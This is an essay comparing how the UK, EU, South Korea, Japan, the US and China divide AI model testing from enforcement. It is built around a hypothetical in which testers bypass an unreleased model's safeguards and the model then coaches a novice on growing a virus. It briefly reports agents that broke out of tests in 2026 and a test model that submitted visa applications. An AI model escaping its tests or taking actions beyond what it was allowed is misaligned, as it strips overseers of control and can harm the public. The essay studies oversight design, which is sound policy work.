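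In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave research and development to a new energy agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had five members with fixed terms and its own research office. The national laboratories went to the energy agency, so without that office the NRC would have relied on the promoters of nuclear power for its science.

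The split helped less than its supporters hoped. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. Critics later complained of the opposite, that an agency responsible only for safety has a strong incentive to delay because it gets no credit for the reactors it approves. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Fixed terms have also proved to be weak protection for commissioners. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had received no reason.

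The EU AI Office somewhat resembles the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) after 1961, because separate units promote and supervise AI under the same leadership. The conflict is milder because the Office doesn't build models, whereas the AEC built reactors, and no one has shown that the Office suppressed a warning. But the European Commission wants Europe to have successful AI companies, and a serious finding against one of the few it has would be unwelcome. Splitting the Office now would divide a small group of specialists for an uncertain gain. A less disruptive safeguard would be to publish the safety unit's assessment, with confidential information removed, whenever the European Commission decides a major case. Commissioners could still overrule their experts, but the public would be able to see when they did.

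The US centre's official tasks include both assessing the security of American systems and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. It cannot approve or forbid a model, so this conflict of interest affects what it measures and publishes. A reader of its reports on Chinese models may reasonably wonder whether it would publish one that found the Chinese model safer. Joint work with a foreign institute reduces that doubt. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that the American and British institutes ran together in July 2026. British officials, who are not responsible for promoting American dominance, would have had to agree to any attempt to shade the result. Joint testing would be more useful for American models, because the centre has a stronger motive to withhold bad results about them.

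## How institutes and regulators are combined

A joint test can give two governments the same facts about a model, but what each can do with them depends on how it has divided the work between testers and enforcers. Suppose a tester finds a way to bypass the safeguards of an unreleased American model, and the model then guides a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The developer plans a worldwide launch in three weeks and says a proper fix would take two months. The UK, the EU, South Korea and the US would each handle this finding differently.

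### The UK: an institute beside sector regulators

The UK AI Security Institute could find the flaw only if the developer had given it access to the model. It would then tell the developer and the security services, and the warning could reach the top of government within a day. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had already pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

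Burnham could then call the developer and ask it to wait, but neither he nor the institute could order it to.

Britain leaves binding rules on AI mostly to the regulators of particular fields, such as medicines, finance and data protection. In *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025) repeated that the government wanted expert regulators to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". This works reasonably well for software in a medical device, because the medicines regulator already knows the manufacturers and the hospitals. But no sector regulator is responsible for stopping a general-purpose model from helping somebody grow a virus. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates the regulators, and that developers can too easily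 pass liability to the businesses that use their models.

The government promised the institute a legal basis before the institute was renamed in February 2025, but by the end of November 2026 it had not introduced a bill to provide one. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers said they would put the institute on a statutory footing and soon consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The statute was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it might not have given the institute any power to compel them. In a December 2025 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that no AI bill would come in that session.

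Ministers have since spoken more firmly without proposing such a bill. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, Burnham asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help, but the only legislation he promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill would tighten security rules for services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office has said the government will look at adding protection against AI systems that evade human oversight. As ministers describe it, though, the bill would protect potential targets of attacks but would not let anyone delay a dangerous model.

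A backbench bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes much further. It would ban AI systems able to overpower or get round the authorities in ways that seriously damage national security, with criminal penalties for developing them. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

Parliament's pressure for a government bill is growing. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of legal access to models, compulsory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also points out that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction build most of the leading models. A British law could still stop those firms from selling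 a model in the UK, but not from building one or releasing it elsewhere.

### The EU: one office that evaluates and enforces

In the EU, a single body, the AI Office, could take the finding from discovery to a proposal to keep the model off the market. It would already know that the model existed, because the developer has to notify it when training passes the legal threshold. But the developer or its outside evaluator would probably learn of the flaw first, and the Code of Practice lets a developer submit its report on a model as late as launch day. Unless a whistleblower or the Scientific Panel warned the Office earlier, it might learn of the danger after the first customers had started using the model.

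Once the Office knew of the finding, its engineers could examine the model and explain the result to the lawyers preparing the case. The Office would not have to persuade a separate regulator that the finding mattered. If the case was urgent enough, the European Commission could use interim measures to keep the model off the market.

The finding could still stall inside the Commission. The Office's specialists prepare the case, but politicians make the biggest decisions, and banning a leading American model would probably start a trade dispute. The Office also has few staff to spare, so it might have to put other work aside for several weeks.

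The developer's engineers might also not volunteer that a second, similar attack had nearly worked, because they know the Office could use their answers against the company.

### South Korea and Japan: an institute under a national law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, allows the science ministry to run an AI safety institute that studies risks, develops test methods and supports the ministry's work. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research centre. The ministry enforces the law, so testing and enforcement are in different organisations under the same minister.

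The Act sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, much as the EU does for high-risk ones. A separate rule covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that most American bills use. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the ministry. Large foreign developers must also appoint a representative in South Korea.

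In the virus case, the institute could help the ministry understand the developer's results. The ministry could then investigate and order the company to stop or correct any breach of the Act. But a developer that carefully assessed the danger, wrote it down and launched anyway could argue that it had complied with the Act. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is also only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

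Another South Korean regulator, the privacy commission, has had a more visible effect. In February 2025 it raised concerns about how the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled personal data, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in the country for about two months. A sector regulator with an established law can therefore move faster than a new AI regulator, but only when the danger falls within its field. The virus case falls outside the privacy commission's field because it involves no misuse of personal data.

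Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, is a lighter law. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, directs companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it has no fines. Japan's institute, part of the government's IT promotion agency, can supply the technical knowledge behind that advice. If officials formally advised a developer not to launch a system, a Japanese company might well comply because it deals with the same ministries every year, but an American developer would have less reason to.

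South Korea has a binding law and Japan does not. The difference matters for duties that cost developers little, such as labelling AI-generated content. But South Korea's $20,000 fine would give a developer almost no extra reason to accept a delay that costs it hundreds of millions of dollars. To secure such a delay, both countries would depend on the developer's concern for its reputation and its relations with the government.

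### The US: shared roles

More people in the US could discover the flaw than in any other country, but no single official there is responsible for deciding what to do about it.

| Body | Main role | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, at NIST | Tests models under voluntary agreements and writes guidance | None |
| NSA | Runs the classified hacking benchmark and decides which models it covers | None under the June 2026 order, which is voluntary |
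| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy and is building an incident-reporting system | None of its own that the government has announced |
| Commerce Department | Oversees NIST and administers export controls | Has restricted models through export controls, on a disputed legal basis |

The roles overlap. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center, CAISSI and other agencies had issued joint guidance on preparing for AI incidents.

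The Super Intelligence Force is the presidential task force meant to bring this work together. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and has until 12 February 2027, 120 days later, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the system developers will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and ways round safeguards.

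The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Stan notes that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules and the first case before the task force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the task force to leave safety standards largely to the industry's planned self-regulatory body, offer voluntary guidance, and consider whether the government needs new powers to oversee that body. Nguyen recommends linking the task force and the industry body through a national laboratory, such as Sandia, that can test frontier models, so that companies aren't the only ones deciding what to measure.

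CAISI would have a good chance of finding the way around the safeguards in the virus case, because developers often give it early access. It would tell the developer and probably the Commerce Department. The NSA's hacking benchmark might miss the danger. Once Michael's system works, it should also receive a warning from the developer.

Several offices would then know, and each could reasonably assume that another was handling it. If a senior official took an interest, the government could act faster than any other government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had Anthropic's models switched off within a day, and two weeks later officials delayed GPT-5.6 with a request. Without a senior official's interest, the model would launch on time, and the public might never learn that the government had known.

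The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The Under Secretary would have to seek public comment before setting them and review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary would also license the private verifiers of the largest developers and set minimum requirements for their assessments. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on which verifiers to license.

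In the virus case, if the developer were large enough to need a verifier, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer a finding of imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a delay. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which should cover a model due for launch in three weeks.

The Under Secretary would be less independent than the title suggests. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate approval that most under secretaries need, and only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. If the Secretary wanted American models to reach foreign markets quickly, an Under Secretary who disagreed would have little protection. The bill also does not require either official to use CAISSI's results, so the government's best testers could be left out of the new procedure.

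### China's filing system and other designs

China comes closest to approving AI services before release. Since August 2023, anyone offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. The regulator's provincial offices review the documents and can test the service themselves. By March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

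Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a provider prepares at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Limiting unnecessary refusals is sensible, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. But a 95% refusal rate allows the model to answer one in twenty of the questions it should refuse, which is far too many for questions such as how to grow a virus.

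Most of the risks the document lists concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and people's rights, so a Chinese model with undetected biology capabilities could pass. The filing rules also do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, or one whose weights it publishes without offering a public service. The regulator can order a service to close, so China can compel companies at the right moment, but it doesn't necessarily look for the most dangerous abilities.

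Knowledge about those abilities is more likely to come from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025. It connects Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several other universities and state-backed institutes, and represents China in discussions with foreign safety bodies. Its members can warn officials about a dangerous result, but the network has no formal role in the filing procedure. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often such warnings reach the internet regulator.

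Singapore has a university-based institute but no general AI law. It is also trying to create a market for testing through its AI Verify Foundation, which ran a 2025 pilot pairing companies that used AI with specialist firms that tested their products. India's institute, announced in January 2025, distributes research to universities and other partners. This lets India use experts who would never join a government office, but results may take longer to reach a minister because no single laboratory owns them. Canada planned to have both an institute and a law. Its institute opened in November 2024, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended two months later.

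The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Speed | Knowledge | Power to compel | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Warnings reach ministers within a day, then wait for the developer | High | None over a model's release | Low, since the institute has no statute |
| EU | Slow in ordinary cases; interim measures could be quick but are untried | Moderate, and dependent on developers' reports | Strong, including withdrawal | High, although legislators have postponed some duties |
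| South Korea | Untested, and an order requires a breach | Moderate | Binding orders with very small fines | High, since the law covers both institute and duties |
| Japan | Advice can be quick | Moderate | None | High for the law, which requires little |
| US | A day in June 2026, but only if senior officials act | High, but spread over several agencies | Strong in practice, doubtful in law | Low, since most of it rests on orders and agreements |
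| China | Before launch, for public services | Hard to judge from outside | Strong within mainland China | High, but officials can change the rules easily |

The UK and the US have the best testers but the least durable arrangements, largely because of how they set up their institutes. Both governments created them without legislation, which let the institutes hire and begin testing within months. Neither legislature has since passed a law to protect or extend the work.

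### Across borders

The finding about the virus would matter to every country where the developer planned to sell the model. Institutes can share such findings through their international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

In December 2025 the network's members, with the UK as coordinator, replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". This suited the US government, which disliked the word. The new name also described the work fairly well, because the network had mostly studied how to test models and had not tried to agree on which ones were too dangerous.

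In the first joint exercise, in 2024, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, completed in 2025, they tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. They also used a model to grade the answers and found that people still had to check its grades.

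A third exercise in 2025 tested agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests for hacking. The teams were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models. The findings are modest and mostly concern older or open models, but they matter to a regulator that wants to use another country's results. If two competent teams can get different scores from the same model, an official needs to know the exact settings before relying on either score.

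No regulator has to accept another country's test of a frontier model. The EU AI Act allows agreements under which certification bodies outside the EU could assess high-risk systems, but it has no similar arrangement for general-purpose models. If the UK institute found a flaw in a model, the EU's AI Office could open its own inquiry based on that result, but it would then have to gather evidence that would stand up in court.

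Medicine has a better system. Since January 2024, the British medicines regulator has been able to rely on approvals by trusted foreign regulators, including those of the US and the EU, when deciding whether to license a drug. It still makes the final decision but doesn't repeat all the work. This works because drug regulators broadly agree on what a good trial looks like and companies can send each of them the same file. AI oversight bodies don't yet have a similar agreement on what a good test looks like or a common file, although the network's work on methods is a necessary start.

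Secrecy is another obstacle. The UK institute gets models under confidential agreements, and a developer might refuse to sign one if the institute could pass details of its models' weaknesses to a European office that could fine it. The US government might also object. In October, the Cabinet Office said the institute was testing the latest models following work with developers "and the US Government". The institute's access may therefore depend on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

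The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, addresses part of this problem. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

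The promise of shared alerts is useful because the agents that broke out of tests in 2026 reached other countries before the news of what they had done. But the signatories could argue that the promise does not cover the virus finding, since the weakness was discovered before release and no incident has happened yet. Burnham's offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries could do more for governments without their own testers. He also hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four proposed principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk.

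### Whether to separate testing from enforcement

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the UK institute should become an independent technical body, not a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI instead wants an independent regulator built on the institute, with authority to set and enforce safety standards.

Separating the institute that tests models from the regulator that enforces the rules keeps testers honest about the regulator's mistakes. If a single body approved a model in March and found a serious flaw in June, publishing the flaw would show that its own approval was wrong, whereas a separate tester would have no approval to defend. This is a better argument for separation than the usual one, which is that developers speak more openly to testers who don't enforce the rules.

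The United States separates investigation from regulation in transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot make rules or ground aircraft. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in 1975 because an investigator may have to blame the department's own regulators. Foreign AI safety institutes would also find it easier to share secret results with a body that cannot fine anyone, which matters a great deal to a country that depends on other countries' access.

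Combining testing and enforcement in one body avoids delay and lost information. If a warning has to pass through four offices, and each independently has an 80% chance of acting on it in time, the chance that it gets through is 0.8^4, or about 41%. With two offices, the chance is 64%. A separate enforcer also needs its own engineers to understand the test results, and there are barely enough engineers for one body. Without them, it will either trust the tester completely or ask for months of further evidence.

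Narayan used an older example in his October speech. Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little, he said, "because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate of four people, who could see conditions for themselves, make regulations and sit as magistrates over the factory owners. In 1844 Parliament gave the powers to make rules and to judge to people with more distance from the case, but let the inspectors keep both investigation and enforcement, including the power to prosecute.

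Keeping an institute separate from the regulator guards against hiding bad news, and combining them guards against failing to act on it. The record of 2026 suggests that inaction is the greater danger for the UK, where the institute publishes unwelcome results but no one can enforce them. One remedy is to give the institute the power to ban models. Another is to require the government to respond to its recommendations. The Transportation Department, for example, must reply to the transport board's recommendations within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses.

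A similar rule would suit an institute that stays separate. Whenever it judged a flaw severe, it would send the finding to a named minister or regulator with the power to delay the launch. That official would have to decide within, say, ten working days and publish the reasons once it was safe. In the virus case, that would leave about a week before the launch. The official would need a few engineers to question the finding, but not a second laboratory. Small countries with too few specialists even for that would do better to put both jobs in one body and have outsiders review its decisions.
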